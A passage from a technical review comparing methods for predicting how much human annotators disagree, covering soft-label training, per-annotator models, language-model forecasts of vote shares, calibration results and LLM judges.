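| Student's t-distribution | 0.381 | 0.050 | 0.118 | 0.032 |

All of these models except direct regression draw some of their weights at random for each prediction and use the standard deviation of the outputs as the predicted spread. If the penalty doesn't include human spread, this standard deviation estimates epistemic uncertainty, and it had almost no relation to disagreement. Training on the spread helped considerably for arousal in AVEC'16 but hardly for valence, although the best network's predictions of mean valence reached 0.400.

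The direct regression model used a different network, so its lower scores don't show that the Gaussian penalty is better. Raj Prabhu and colleagues chose the t-distribution because it tolerates outliers in small samples, but it added little. Their penalty compares the ratings with a Gaussian prediction, so it depends only on the mean and variance of the distribution assumed for the ratings. Using a t-distribution can therefore only rescale the target variance.

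### Second opinions on eye scans

The best-known argument for predicting disagreement directly is in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2018), which aimed to find patients whose doctors would disagree. Doctors may know a patient's history, while the model sees only an image x. For each patient, let p be the shares of doctors who would give each grade, and let U(p) measure their disagreement, for example as the chance that two doctors differ. The right prediction is the average disagreement among patients with that image, E[U(p) | x]. A classifier instead averages the shares and then calculates the disagreement from that average, U(E[p | x]).

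The classifier never underestimates the variance, the entropy or the chance that two doctors differ, and it overestimates them whenever p varies between patients who look the same to the model. For the chance that two doctors differ, the excess equals the variance of each grade's share between those patients, summed over the grades. A second vote per item reveals this same variation.

The classifier can also fail to rank items by how much doctors disagree. In an example from Raghu and colleagues, half the items are numbers drawn from a bell curve centered on −1, and half from one centered on +1. Doctors see the number and judge which curve it came from, while the model sees only its size, not its sign. Doctors split almost evenly at 0.1 or −0.1. Two of them disagree 49.5% of the time there, but only 3.5% of the time at 2 or −2. Since both signs are equally likely, the classifier predicts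 a 50/50 split for every item. A model trained on disagreement can learn both rates, because disagreement depends only on the number's size.

Raghu and colleagues tested direct prediction of disagreement on photographs of the retina, which doctors had graded from 1 to 5 for diabetic eye disease. Most photographs had one to three grades. Each model was scored on how often it ranked a high-disagreement photograph above a low-disagreement one. A classifier trained on the share of doctors who gave each grade scored 73.4%, or 76.6% with a retrained and recalibrated final stage. A model trained to predict disagreement directly scored 78.1%. When disagreement was defined as the variance of the grades, the best scores were 70.6% for the classifier and 74.8% for direct prediction.

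In a smaller set, specialists had graded each photograph, typically more than ten times, before a panel agreed on a grade. Raghu and colleagues ranked these photographs by the average distance between the individual grades and the panel's. Rank correlations with this order were 0.638 to 0.660 for the classifiers and 0.665 to 0.682 for the direct models. A ranking based on four doctors' grades reached 0.641, and one based on five reached 0.676, so predicting directly improved the ranking about as much as adding a fifth doctor. This test measures shared error as well as spread, since doctors who all make the same mistake agree with each other but not with the panel.

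The theorem may not be the main reason for the advantage. Raghu and colleagues also blurred CIFAR-10 images and drew labels that became more random with the blur, so that no information was hidden from the model. Direct prediction still did better, by 85.3% to 79.1%, perhaps because it can use signs of blur instead of what the picture shows.

Raghu and colleagues' claim that direct prediction is unbiased also assumes that the model learns from the true disagreement. They used the observed share of each grade to calculate the chance that two doctors disagree. On average, this gives half the true value when a photograph has two grades and two-thirds when it has three, so the training targets partly reflect how many doctors graded each photograph. They converted the targets to "high" and "low" before training, but this doesn't necessarily remove the problem.

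### A share for every label

Soft-label training keeps the ordinary classifier but replaces the majority label with the human shares πₖ. The usual penalty is cross-entropy,

L = −Σₖ πₖ ln fₖ,

which is lowest when every predicted share fₖ equals πₖ. Researchers calculate the entropy or variance from the predicted shares afterwards, so Raghu and colleagues' objection applies here too. In return, the model also predicts which answer most people would give.

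Cross-entropy ignores the order of a rating scale. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* tested several alternatives on offensive, hateful and toxic comments. One is earth mover's distance, with or without an added penalty for errors in the mean rating. Another, cumulative cross-entropy, turns the scale into yes/no questions, such as whether the rating is above 0 or above 1.

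The study also trained a simple baseline and a regression that predicts variance directly. All the models use the same text features and network architecture. The baseline learns to predict only the share p of ratings above the midpoint of the scale, and its predicted variance is p(1 − p). In the table, r is the rank correlation between predicted and human variance, and MSE is the mean squared error of the predicted variance.

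| Training target | Offensive: r | Offensive: MSE | Hate: r | Hate: MSE | Toxic: r | Toxic: MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no share | 0.344 | 0.218 | 0.435 | 0.275 | 0.290 | 2.203 |
| Variance | 0.389 | 0.195 | 0.424 | 0.197 | 0.308 | 1.005 |
| Shares, earth mover's distance | 0.393 | 0.227 | 0.454 | 0.216 | 0.307 | 1.179 |
| Shares, earth mover's plus mean | 0.386 | 0.206 | 0.445 | 0.197 | 0.303 | 1.087 |
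| Shares, cumulative cross-entropy | 0.371 | 0.248 | 0.449 | 0.204 | 0.306 | 1.056 |
| Shares, KL divergence | 0.372 | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.206 | 0.298 | 1.061 |

The yes/no baseline reaches 88%, 96% and 94% of the best correlation on the three datasets, and on hate speech it beats the variance regression. So a single predicted share ranks comments by disagreement almost as well as a full distribution of ratings. The baseline's variance is highest when raters are evenly divided around the midpoint, so it mostly identifies comments that are neither clearly acceptable nor clearly offensive. Since spread depends partly on the average rating, much of the correlation of 0.3 to 0.45 could come from predicting how offensive a comment is.

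The other models may still have learned something more about disagreement. Human variance may depend mostly on the average rating in these datasets, and noise from the small number of ratings could hide a real advantage.

The variance regression has or ties for the lowest squared error on all three datasets. Models that predict shares can overstate the variance of comments they can't tell apart, as Raghu and colleagues' argument implies, and the study finds that these models rarely predict a variance near zero. The study suggests that regression fits noise in the targets, which could explain why its correlations aren't always the highest. Differences of 0.01 or less are too small to interpret without error margins.

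All the models' predictions cluster near the middle, which is partly what good forecasts should do. If predictions have a correlation of r with the human variances, the squared error is lowest when the predictions' standard deviation is r times that of the human variances. At a correlation of 0.4, the best predictions therefore have a standard deviation only 40% as large. Some of the highest human variances are also due to chance in which four or five people rated the comment, and no model could predict those from the text.

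### Polarized comments

Variance doesn't show whether people take opposite sides. On a scale from 0 to 4, ratings split evenly between 0 and 2 have a variance of 1, and so do ratings split evenly between 1 and 3. Only in the second case do some people call the comment toxic while others call it harmless. The study's opposition index separates the two:

index = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid),

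where the three terms are the shares of ratings at the low end, at the high end and in the middle. On the five-point scale, 0 and 1 are low, and 3 and 4 are high. The index is 0 for the split between 0 and 2, and 1 for the split between 1 and 3.

The models can distinguish comments with no opposition from those with a moderate amount. But when the index calculated from the ratings is close to 1, they predict only about 0.4. The study suggests that such comments are too rare to learn from, that a few stray ratings can inflate the index, and that extreme splits depend on raters' politics and experiences, which can't be seen in the text.

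Chance alone can produce a sizable gap between the predicted and observed index. Suppose the true shares for a comment are 60% low, 10% middle and 30% high, which gives an index of 0.54. Four raters have a 19% chance of splitting two low and two high, which makes the observed index 1. A perfect model would still predict 0.54 and appear to underestimate the opposition. This explanation is weaker for the hate-speech data, which have about 11 ratings per comment.

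### One output per annotator

A model can also learn how each annotator labels. *Dealing with Disagreements* tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 people had labeled as hateful or not. In the multi-task version, one shared language model processes the post, and each annotator has a separate output layer. For post i, the penalty adds up the errors for the annotators who labeled it:

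Lᵢ = −Σⱼ [yᵢⱼ ln fᵢⱼ + (1 − yᵢⱼ) ln(1 − fᵢⱼ)],

where yᵢⱼ is annotator j's label (1 for hateful, 0 for not) and fᵢⱼ is the predicted probability that this annotator says "hateful". For a new post, the model predicts a label for all 18 annotators, including those who would never have seen it. The variance of these 18 labels is the predicted spread.

The study also tried 18 separate models and a version with a single shared output layer. In all three approaches, the predicted spread tracked disagreement better than an ordinary classifier's probability or the variation produced by dropout. The separate models did slightly better than the other two but took 158 minutes to train, compared with about 22. On six emotions from GoEmotions, the multi-task model also beat both the classifier's probability and dropout, except for joy in the full dataset. Some of that dataset's 82 annotators had fewer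 than 100 training labels, and a few had never marked a particular emotion as present, so their output layers had little to learn from.

A model trained directly on the variance of the Gab labels, without annotators' identities, predicted disagreement with a correlation of 0.47, about the same as the multi-task model. Knowing who gave each label therefore did little to improve predictions of how much people disagree.

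In principle, separate outputs can capture only consistent differences between annotators. Suppose a model can't tell a set of comments apart, and 60% of all votes on them are "yes". The table shows, for three situations, the variance each design would learn with unlimited data.

| Situation | Human variance per comment | Gaussian | Soft label | Variance regression | One output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
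| The same 60% of people always say "yes" | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Every comment splits 60/40, with different people each time | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 60% of comments are unanimous "yes", 40% unanimous "no" | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |

In the second situation, every annotator has a 60% chance of saying "yes", so the predicted labels are all "yes" and show no disagreement. Variance regression is correct in all three situations, but it doesn't predict which answer people favor, and its noisy targets reduce its advantage in practice.

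The Gab results also show some overlap with general confidence. The uncertainty from the models with annotator outputs mostly correlated at 0.6 to 0.7 with the two ordinary measures. The multi-task model's predicted variance averaged 0.049 when it predicted the majority label correctly and 0.170 when it didn't, so a high predicted spread also signals a likely mistake.

Separate outputs are more useful when it matters whose opinion the model predicts. *More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025) reports that models of individual annotators, mapped to a new collection of emotional speech without being trained on it, often outperform models trained on that collection's combined labels.

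### Human votes on ambiguous digits

Collecting several votes per item also corrects wrong labels, so an improvement from soft labels may have little to do with disagreement. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* separates the two effects. Its 480 annotators judged handwritten digits and artificial images that blend two digits, averaging six people per image. The blended images already had labels based on a classifier's probabilities. The majority vote differed from the original label on about 3% of the handwritten digits and 33% of the blended images.

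The study trained small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels or the new vote shares. The table gives the KL divergence between one network's predictions and the human vote shares on test images, so lower is better. Images are "disputed" if the annotators weren't unanimous.

| Training labels | Handwritten, unanimous | Handwritten, disputed | Blended, unanimous | Blended, disputed |
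|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.178 | 2.214 | 0.529 | 1.612 |
| New majority | 0.175 | 1.661 | 0.266 | 0.905 |
| Vote shares | 0.181 | 0.669 | 0.262 | 0.479 |

Once the majority labels were corrected, vote shares helped only on disputed images. They accounted for 64% of the total improvement on disputed handwritten digits and 38% on disputed blended digits, where correcting the majority label accounted for the other 62%.

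Training on vote shares also made confidence follow people's doubts more closely. When another of the networks was trained on vote shares for the blended digits, its confidence had a rank correlation of −0.72 with the share of annotators who were unsure about an image. The correlation was −0.38 with majority labels and −0.10 with the classifier's labels, which were a poor substitute for human votes. But the study measured confidence over the last five rounds of training, so these correlations may partly reflect how closely the networks fitted the votes they were given. The vote shares also gave less weight to "unsure" answers, so the training target already contained some of the doubt used in the test.

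### Training on votes or recalibrating

The digit study compares training labels, but doesn't test whether recalibrating a network trained on majority labels would have helped as much. Bisharat and colleagues made that comparison on their Instagram comments, which were labeled mild, moderate or severe. They trained one model on majority labels and an otherwise identical model on vote shares. Two more models used softened majority labels. The table gives Brier scores against the human shares, before and after fitting the 12-number grid to the votes.

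| Training target | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.294 | 0.144 |
| Majority label, smoothed evenly | 0.271 | 0.143 |
| Majority label, softened by severity | 0.167 | 0.143 |
| Vote shares | 0.155 | 0.137 |

Before recalibration, softening by severity achieved 91% of the large apparent improvement from training on vote shares, without using those shares. This method gives every comment whose majority label is "mild" the same target of about 67% mild, 24% moderate and 9% severe. Most of the improvement therefore came from making the model less certain and shifting probability mainly to the nearest severity levels, not from learning how annotators divided over each comment.

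Recalibrating the model trained on majority labels also gave a better score than training on vote shares without recalibration. Recalibration alone closed 67% of the gap to the best score that five noisy votes allow, and adding training on vote shares raised this to 70%. This small gain appeared in all five repeated training runs. On two other datasets, training on vote shares raised the best result from 63% to 67% for irony and from 27% to 32% for abuse directed at chatbots.

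Training on vote shares didn't help the model identify which comments people would dispute. The rank correlation between its uncertainty and the entropy of the votes was 0.117, compared with 0.116 for a classifier trained on majority labels. Training on vote shares clearly raised the entropy correlation in Kohli's experiment on sentence pairs, but that experiment had 100 votes per item instead of five. With only five votes per comment and so few unanimous comments, much of the difference in entropy between comments may be noise, which would make disagreement hard to learn and to test.

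## Do large language models know how much people disagree?

A large language model can label a comment without training on that task because it follows a written prompt. The models in the previous section learned from annotators' votes, but a language model used this way is usually given none, so its forecast of disagreement has to come from what it has already learned about language and people. Researchers obtain this forecast in several ways, and they don't all ask the model the same question.

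### Four ways to get a distribution

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a probability for every possible next token. If the prompt asks for a rating from 1 to 5, researchers can take the probabilities of those five digits and rescale them to sum to 1. The results, called token probabilities, are often unavailable for commercial models. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) got usable token probabilities from none of the 19 language models they reached through online services.

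Repeated sampling needs only the answers. Researchers ask the same question many times and count how often each label comes back. The result depends on the sampling temperature τ, which works like the temperature in temperature scaling. For a one-token answer with token probabilities fₖ, label k appears with probability

fₖ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ fⱼ^(1/τ).

At τ = 1 this equals the token probability. At τ = 0.7 a 70/30 split becomes 77/23, and at τ = 0 the model always gives its top answer. Small samples also add noise, so with ten answers, an estimate of a true share of 0.7 is typically off by about 0.14.

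The other two methods have the model write down its estimates as numbers. Stated confidence is its estimate of the chance that its answer is correct, and a verbalized distribution is its estimate of the share of people who would choose each label. For example, if 70 in 100 people would call a comment toxic, an accurate verbalized distribution would assign 70% to "toxic".

| Method | Prompt | Ideal result for this comment |
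|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Is this comment toxic? | 1 for "yes" if the task is to give the majority label, 0.7 if it is to answer like a random person |
| Repeated sampling | The same, asked many times | The same |
| Stated confidence | How likely is your answer to be correct? | About 100% if "correct" means the majority label, 70% if it means one random person's label |
| Verbalized distribution | What percentage of people would call this toxic? | 70% |

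Only the last prompt is directly about the spread of opinion. A model that represented the disagreement perfectly could still correctly answer "yes" to the first prompt every time.

### Asking for the percentage

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* compares verbalized distributions with repeated sampling in 60 setups. The setups combine these two methods with five model sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, three kinds of reasoning, and prompts with or without five worked examples. The models date from about 2024 and early 2025. The five datasets cover hate speech on Gab, preferences between chatbot answers from HelpSteer2, and positive, negative and ambiguous emotions from GoEmotions. All the prompts included the annotation guidelines and told the model to consider why people might disagree.

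Verbalized distributions had a higher variance correlation than sampling in 95% of 120 matched comparisons and were closer to the human shares in 92.5%. Sampling was usually better at predicting the majority label.

The wording of the prompts explains at least part of this gap. In the sampling setups, the study asked the model ten times per item for the most likely human label. If people split 60/40 on an item, the correct answer was the majority label all ten times, which gives a predicted variance of zero. The comparison shows that researchers who want a percentage should ask for one. It is weaker evidence about sampling itself, because the study didn't sample answers to a prompt that asked the model to respond as one randomly chosen annotator.

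The next table gives variance correlations for verbalized distributions without worked examples, on 1,000 randomly chosen items per dataset. The first three rows are averages over the five model sizes. The fourth gives the best result from any single language model. The last row is for DeBERTa-V3, a much smaller network trained for the study on thousands of human vote shares.

| | Chatbot preferences | Hate speech | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Ambiguous emotion |
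|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models, direct answer | 0.143 | 0.362 | 0.183 | 0.337 | 0.096 |
| Chat models, step by step | 0.177 | 0.363 | 0.192 | 0.329 | 0.116 |
| Reasoning models | 0.136 | 0.374 | 0.236 | 0.331 | 0.121 |
| Best single language model | 0.230 | 0.461 | 0.274 | 0.444 | 0.183 |
| DeBERTa-V3, trained on votes | 0.020 | 0.554 | 0.336 | 0.530 | 0.289 |

All these averages are positive, so the language models can predict to some extent which items people dispute. The small trained network still beats the best language model on four datasets. On chatbot preferences, that network scores almost zero, and so does ModernBERT, another small network, at 0.003.

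For chatbot answers, those two networks probably learned little more than to predict a nearly even split. Their F1 scores for the majority preference were only 0.56 and 0.58, compared with 0.74 for the best language model. A small network may lack the general knowledge needed to judge which of two long answers is more helpful, but it can learn what annotators call hateful from thousands of labeled comments.

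Worked examples raised the variance correlation in 80% of comparisons for hate speech, but usually lowered it for chatbot preferences. Larger models tended to do better, although size improved predictions of the majority label more reliably than predictions of disagreement. On negative emotions, larger models did worse.

### Do reasoning models do worse?

The study's main claim is about training, and it compares each reasoning model with a chat model built on the same base. Chat models learn from people's ratings of their answers, while reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 also learn by reinforcement on problems with checkable answers, mainly mathematics and code. Of the reasoning models in the study, only the largest, DeepSeek-R1, was trained this way directly, and the smaller ones, such as R1-Distill-Llama-70B, learned by imitating its output.

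The study also tested 200 strongly disputed items from each dataset. On each item, at least two annotators dissented and the minority made up between a third and a half of the votes. Reasoning models were closer to the human shares than chat models in only 18% of comparisons. Asking a chat model to reason step by step improved its result in 70% of comparisons. The table shows the average distance between the predicted and actual share, so lower is better. Again, the language models had no worked examples.

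| | Chatbot preferences | Hate speech | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Ambiguous emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models, direct answer | 0.272 | 0.233 | 0.294 | 0.279 | 0.223 |
| Chat models, step by step | 0.202 | 0.207 | 0.237 | 0.217 | 0.193 |
| Reasoning models | 0.240 | 0.222 | 0.260 | 0.261 | 0.246 |
| ModernBERT, trained on votes | 0.094 | 0.246 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.138 |

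Chat models that answered step by step beat the reasoning models on all five datasets. But on four of the five, the reasoning models did better than chat models that answered directly, so the evidence against reasoning models is less uniform than it looks from the 18% figure.

A program could also do well on this test by answering "50%" every time. The minority share is always between 1/3 and 1/2, so the program would never be off by more than 0.167. Every average error the table gives for a language model is higher than that. ModernBERT has the best score on chatbot preferences, even though its variance correlation there was nearly zero. A good score on these items therefore shows that a model makes moderate predictions, which it might also do on items where everyone agrees.

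Results on the random items suggest that reasoning models mainly make more extreme predictions. On these items, their predictions were closer to the human shares than those of chat models in 62% of comparisons. This difference is statistically significant according to the study's table, although the table and text conflict on this. Many of the items have near-unanimous votes, so extreme predictions are often right. Reasoning models did better in 40% of comparisons on variance correlation, which measures whether a model ranks items by disagreement, but the difference wasn't significant. The study gives good evidence that reasoning models understate strong disagreement, but little evidence that they are worse at detecting it.

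This account fits a close reading of 40 items on which DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart gave different forecasts. In 85% of cases, the reasoning model's text focused on the annotation guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model's text discussed how people's backgrounds might differ. Making the reasoning models think for longer, by replacing the marker that ends their reasoning with the word "Wait", rarely produced a significant improvement.

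### Why calibration is a separate ability

The same study addresses an apparent conflict with Yoon and colleagues (2025), who found that this kind of reasoning makes models better calibrated about their own answers. It argues that calibration and predicting disagreement are "orthogonal abilities", because a model that is fully confident in a label chosen by 60% of people has zero calibration error but misses the 40% who disagree.

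This is the oracle argument in reverse, and it shows that the two abilities have different targets. To call them "orthogonal" is to make the stronger claim that skill at one is unrelated to skill at the other. To test that, researchers would have to measure both abilities in the same models and compare models that do well on one with models that do well on the other.

Ibrahim and Zaki measured the calibration of language models available in September 2026 on 18 social science tasks, including politeness, hate speech and political ideology, with 7,977 items in total. Each model gave a label and, in the same reply, a confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows medians over the 15 tasks used for the main results.

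| Model | Expected calibration error | Share of items with confidence of at least 0.9 | Accuracy on those items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 0.259 | 0.862 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 0.192 | 0.953 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.075 | 0.095 | 0.942 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.189 | 0.742 | 0.797 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 0.862 | 0.637 |

Earlier research found that models' stated confidence was consistently too high. That is no longer true of every model, since the three best here had median errors of 0.075 or less. But an answer counts as correct in these figures if it matches the one agreed label for an item, and Ibrahim and Zaki point out that trained annotators disagree about many of these concepts. Good calibration here is therefore not evidence that confidence follows the spread of opinion.

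Low accuracy isn't a sign of human disagreement either. On a task about empathy in peer-support conversations, Opus 5 matched the agreed label only 38.6% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.514, so its average confidence was probably close to 0.9. A RoBERTa classifier trained on that task in an earlier study had a macro-F1 score (F1 averaged over the labels) of 71.6, while none of the 19 language models exceeded 31.4. The labels were consistent enough for a small classifier to learn the pattern from examples, but the language models hadn't learned it. Their stated uncertainty was low, even though it should have been high for epistemic reasons.

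The study also tested Jev, TypeSafe's "decision model", which returns a probability for each permitted label instead of text. Its median calibration error was 0.157. Jev's probabilities would forecast how people's votes split only if its training rewarded it for predicting individual people's labels instead of agreed ones. TypeSafe has published neither the reward nor the data used in training.

### Sampling emotions 640,000 times

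Inoshita and colleagues compared human and model uncertainty about emotions by repeatedly sampling the models' answers. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B without giving them worked examples. Each model labeled 2,000 GoEmotions comments and rated 2,000 sentences from EmoBank, a dataset with continuous emotion ratings. Each model answered every item ten times at each of four temperatures, for a total of 640,000 responses.

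On GoEmotions, the rank correlations between human and model entropy were all between 0.20 and 0.24 for the language models, compared with 0.47 for a RoBERTa classifier trained on the dataset. The classifier's average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the annotators was also lower, at 0.299 compared with 0.453 to 0.587 for the language models.

Each comment had only three to five annotators, which limits how well any model could predict human entropy. If three annotators each choose a different emotion, the entropy is 1.10, and if five do, it is 1.61. Human entropy therefore depends partly on how many people labeled a comment, which a model can't infer from the text. Complete agreement and complete disagreement were also far more common among the 2,000 comments than in GoEmotions as a whole. This selection makes human entropy vary more, which usually raises a correlation.

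The comparison with RoBERTa may also overstate the benefit of training. Inoshita and colleagues say they drew their test comments from the full dataset of 58,011, which includes the portion RoBERTa was trained on. RoBERTa had probably seen many of the test comments with their labels, so some of its advantage could come from memorization. Training probably still helps, because models trained on vote shares also had much higher entropy correlations in Alies and colleagues' experiments on comments from the same source.

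Inoshita and colleagues conclude that closing the gap requires training on the task rather than a larger model. But their four models provide only weak evidence about size, since two have 8 billion parameters and the other two are the cheaper versions in their families. The 60-setup study covered a much wider range of sizes and found that larger models usually had higher variance correlations.

Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 brought every model closer to the human distributions. Its effect on the entropy correlation varied.

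| Model | Divergence, τ = 0 | Divergence, τ = 1 | Entropy correlation, τ = 0 | Entropy correlation, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.575 | 0.554 | 0.216 | 0.209 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.624 | 0.576 | 0.146 | 0.207 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.636 | 0.568 | 0.161 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.547 | 0.454 | 0.114 | 0.210 |

The correlations at τ = 0 are odd, because a model that gives a comment the same single label every time has zero entropy on every comment, which leaves the correlation undefined. The models must have named several emotions in some answers, or varied their answers even at τ = 0. If they named several, much of the measured entropy reflects how many emotions a model lists for a comment. GPT-5.4-mini's correlation hardly changes with temperature, which is what we would expect if it came mostly from these lists.

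Three of the four models also differed from people in which emotions they chose. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B chose disapproval 16 to 27 percentage points too often and neutral too seldom. Models came closest to people on emotions with obvious vocabulary. The correlation between the human and model shares was 0.59 to 0.76 for gratitude, compared with 0.05 to 0.18 for realization, which readers usually have to infer from context.

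Such consistent biases are easy to correct with some human votes. Isotonic regression, fitted separately for each emotion, lowered the divergence by 12.0% for GPT-5.4-mini, 11.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. For Qwen3-8B, whose errors were less one-sided, it raised the divergence from 0.453 to 0.471. Temperature scaling changed every model's divergence by less than 5%. Even after the best correction, all four models were much further from the annotators than RoBERTa was.

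### Language models as judges

Companies and researchers now use language models instead of people to judge other models' answers. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual training of these judges is unsuited to matters of taste, because each example, like a majority label, records only one preferred answer even where people's preferences differ.

A judge's token probabilities can still help predict human preferences. Wang, Zhang and Choi, in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the average of a judge's distribution over scores predicts these preferences better than its most likely score. If the most likely score for two answers is 4, but the judge gives some probability to 5 for one and to 3 for the other, the first gets a higher average. However, the probabilities can help identify the better answer without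 showing how many people would disagree.

*Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) compared the token probabilities of four language-model judges with the distribution of human ratings. The judges date from 2024 and have 7 to 14 billion parameters. The 14 benchmarks cover summaries, conversations, chatbot answers, ChaosNLI, sentiment and moral judgments. The table gives the average Jensen–Shannon distance between the two distributions. Its maximum is 0.833 because the paper uses natural logarithms.

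| Judge | Uncorrected | Best correction of the output | Human-Residual Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.565 | 0.377 | 0.352 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.490 | 0.387 | 0.367 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.555 | 0.367 | 0.350 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (10 benchmarks) | 0.551 | 0.356 | 0.336 |

The corrections in the middle column transform the judge's scores. They include temperature scaling, the Dirichlet grid that Tao and colleagues used, and NAPHA, a method by Steindl and colleagues (2026) that accounts for the judge's entropy. For Qwen2.5-7B, the Dirichlet grid did best, at 0.377, compared with 0.396 for the better of two versions of NAPHA.

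Human-Residual Steering adds a small vector to the judge's internal representation of the item at one layer of the network, and the remaining layers turn the altered representation into new rating probabilities. A linear formula computes the vector from the original representation and the original rating scores. Lyu and colleagues use proper scoring rules to fit this formula to individual people's ratings, leaving the judge's weights unchanged.

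They also calculated how much steering could achieve if it used each test item's human ratings to choose the vector. The distance for Qwen2.5-7B fell to 0.179. This shows that the judge can output something close to the human distribution when pushed in the right direction, but not that it already contains the right answer, because the human ratings supplied the direction. When steering had to predict the vector without those ratings, the distance was 0.352.

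Much of the original mismatch has little to do with disagreement. On the consistency of summaries, Qwen2.5-7B's distance was 0.772, close to the maximum, so the judge must have put most of its probability on ratings that people rarely gave. Understating the spread can't produce a distance that large. If 90% of people choose the top rating and a judge gives it a probability of 1, the distance is 0.19. The Dirichlet grid cut the distance on this benchmark to 0.209, and seems to have done so mainly by moving probability to the ratings people use.

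On ChaosNLI, where people do disagree, the uncorrected distance was 0.371. A single temperature fitted to the votes lowered it to 0.220, and steering lowered it to 0.198. The temperature alone achieved 87% of steering's improvement, although it adjusts every sentence pair in the same way. For this judge, as for the classifiers in earlier sections, most of the measured gap came from general overconfidence.

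Changing the judge's weights works slightly better. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) trains judges to minimize the KL divergence from human rating distributions, and slightly perturbs those distributions during training so that the judge doesn't depend on their exact values. When Lyu and colleagues applied this approach to Qwen2.5-7B, the distance fell to 0.338, but they had to train 88 times as many parameters as steering does. These distances don't measure whether a judge can identify which answers people dispute.

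### Questions with several right answers

When a language model gives different answers to the same factual question, researchers often take this as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge to answer it. The most popular measure of this variation is semantic entropy. A program samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", and computes the entropy of the groups. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) show why this approach fails for questions with more than one right answer, such as "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?"

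A model's error here is the KL divergence between the true distribution of answers and the model's distribution. If only one answer is right, the divergence is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer. A model that spreads its probability widely can't give much to the right answer, so high entropy guarantees a large error. If several answers are right, high entropy no longer guarantees a large error.

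| Model's probabilities for two answers | Entropy | Error if only the first is right | Error if the true split is 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.05 | 0.199 | 0.051 | 0.830 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

The less certain model is worse in the third column and perfect in the fourth. Nothing in its probabilities shows which case applies.

Tomov and colleagues tested this on six models from 2024 and 2025, the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B. They measured how often the question with the higher semantic entropy in a pair also had the larger error, where chance is 50%. The figure was 73% to 91% on TriviaQA, whose questions have one answer, but only 52% to 59% on MAQA, whose questions have several, and 57% to 67% on AmbigQA. When they used disagreement among three different language models as the measure instead, the figure fell from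 at least 85% on TriviaQA to about 50% on MAQA. For many of the measures, errors on the most ambiguous questions were larger where the models seemed more certain.

The "true" distributions in this experiment come from text, not from people. Tomov and colleagues set the target split for "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?" by counting how often Wikipedia mentions each princess together with the subject of the question. Elsa had 188 mentions and Anna 91, so the target is 67/33. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar distributions, but they also measure how often writers mention a fact. People might split differently if asked the question. A model that always answers "Elsa" is never wrong, but the experiment counts its distance from the target as error. Some AmbigQA questions are also ambiguous only because of their wording and would have a single answer if rephrased.

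The experiment therefore tests whether language models' spread still indicates ignorance when a question has more than one good answer, not whether the models predict human opinion. For these models, the spread barely indicated ignorance. Tomov and colleagues suggest training models to represent both kinds of uncertainty, and cite the pair-based method of Johnson and colleagues as an example. Applying that method to a language model would require at least two independent answers to each training question.

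## When does the difference change a decision?

Developers use a model's uncertainty to decide which items to hand to a person, when to ask a user a question, and how strongly to train a chatbot toward one answer over another. The model's own confidence is enough for some of these decisions, but others should depend on how much people disagree, which the model's confidence doesn't show.

### Passing items to people

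Suppose a moderation system acts automatically when its top probability is at least 0.8 and sends every other comment to a reviewer. The table gives four invented comments. Distance is the total variation distance between the model's probabilities and the human shares.

| Comment | People who say "toxic" | Model's probability of "toxic" | What the 0.8 rule does | Distance | Distance plus model entropy |
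|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain insult | 0.98 | 0.97 | Acts | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| New slang | 0.98 | 0.55 | Sends to reviewer | 0.43 | 1.12 |
| Sarcastic joke | 0.55 | 0.55 | Sends to reviewer | 0 | 0.69 |
| Political jibe | 0.55 | 0.97 | Acts | 0.42 | 0.55 |

Review helps a great deal with the slang. If the model has a 55% chance of being correct, its answer would match a randomly chosen reader's about 55% of the time, while a reviewer's would match another reader's 96% of the time (0.98² + 0.02²). A single reviewer adds nothing for the joke, because two readers agree about it only 50.5% of the time and the outcome depends on who is on duty. The joke needs a panel or a written policy, and the system can identify that need only from a forecast of the votes. The rule removes the jibe without sending it for review, although 45% of readers would object. Real classifiers have the same problem,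 since Singh and Pakrashi found plenty of human disagreement above a threshold of 0.95.

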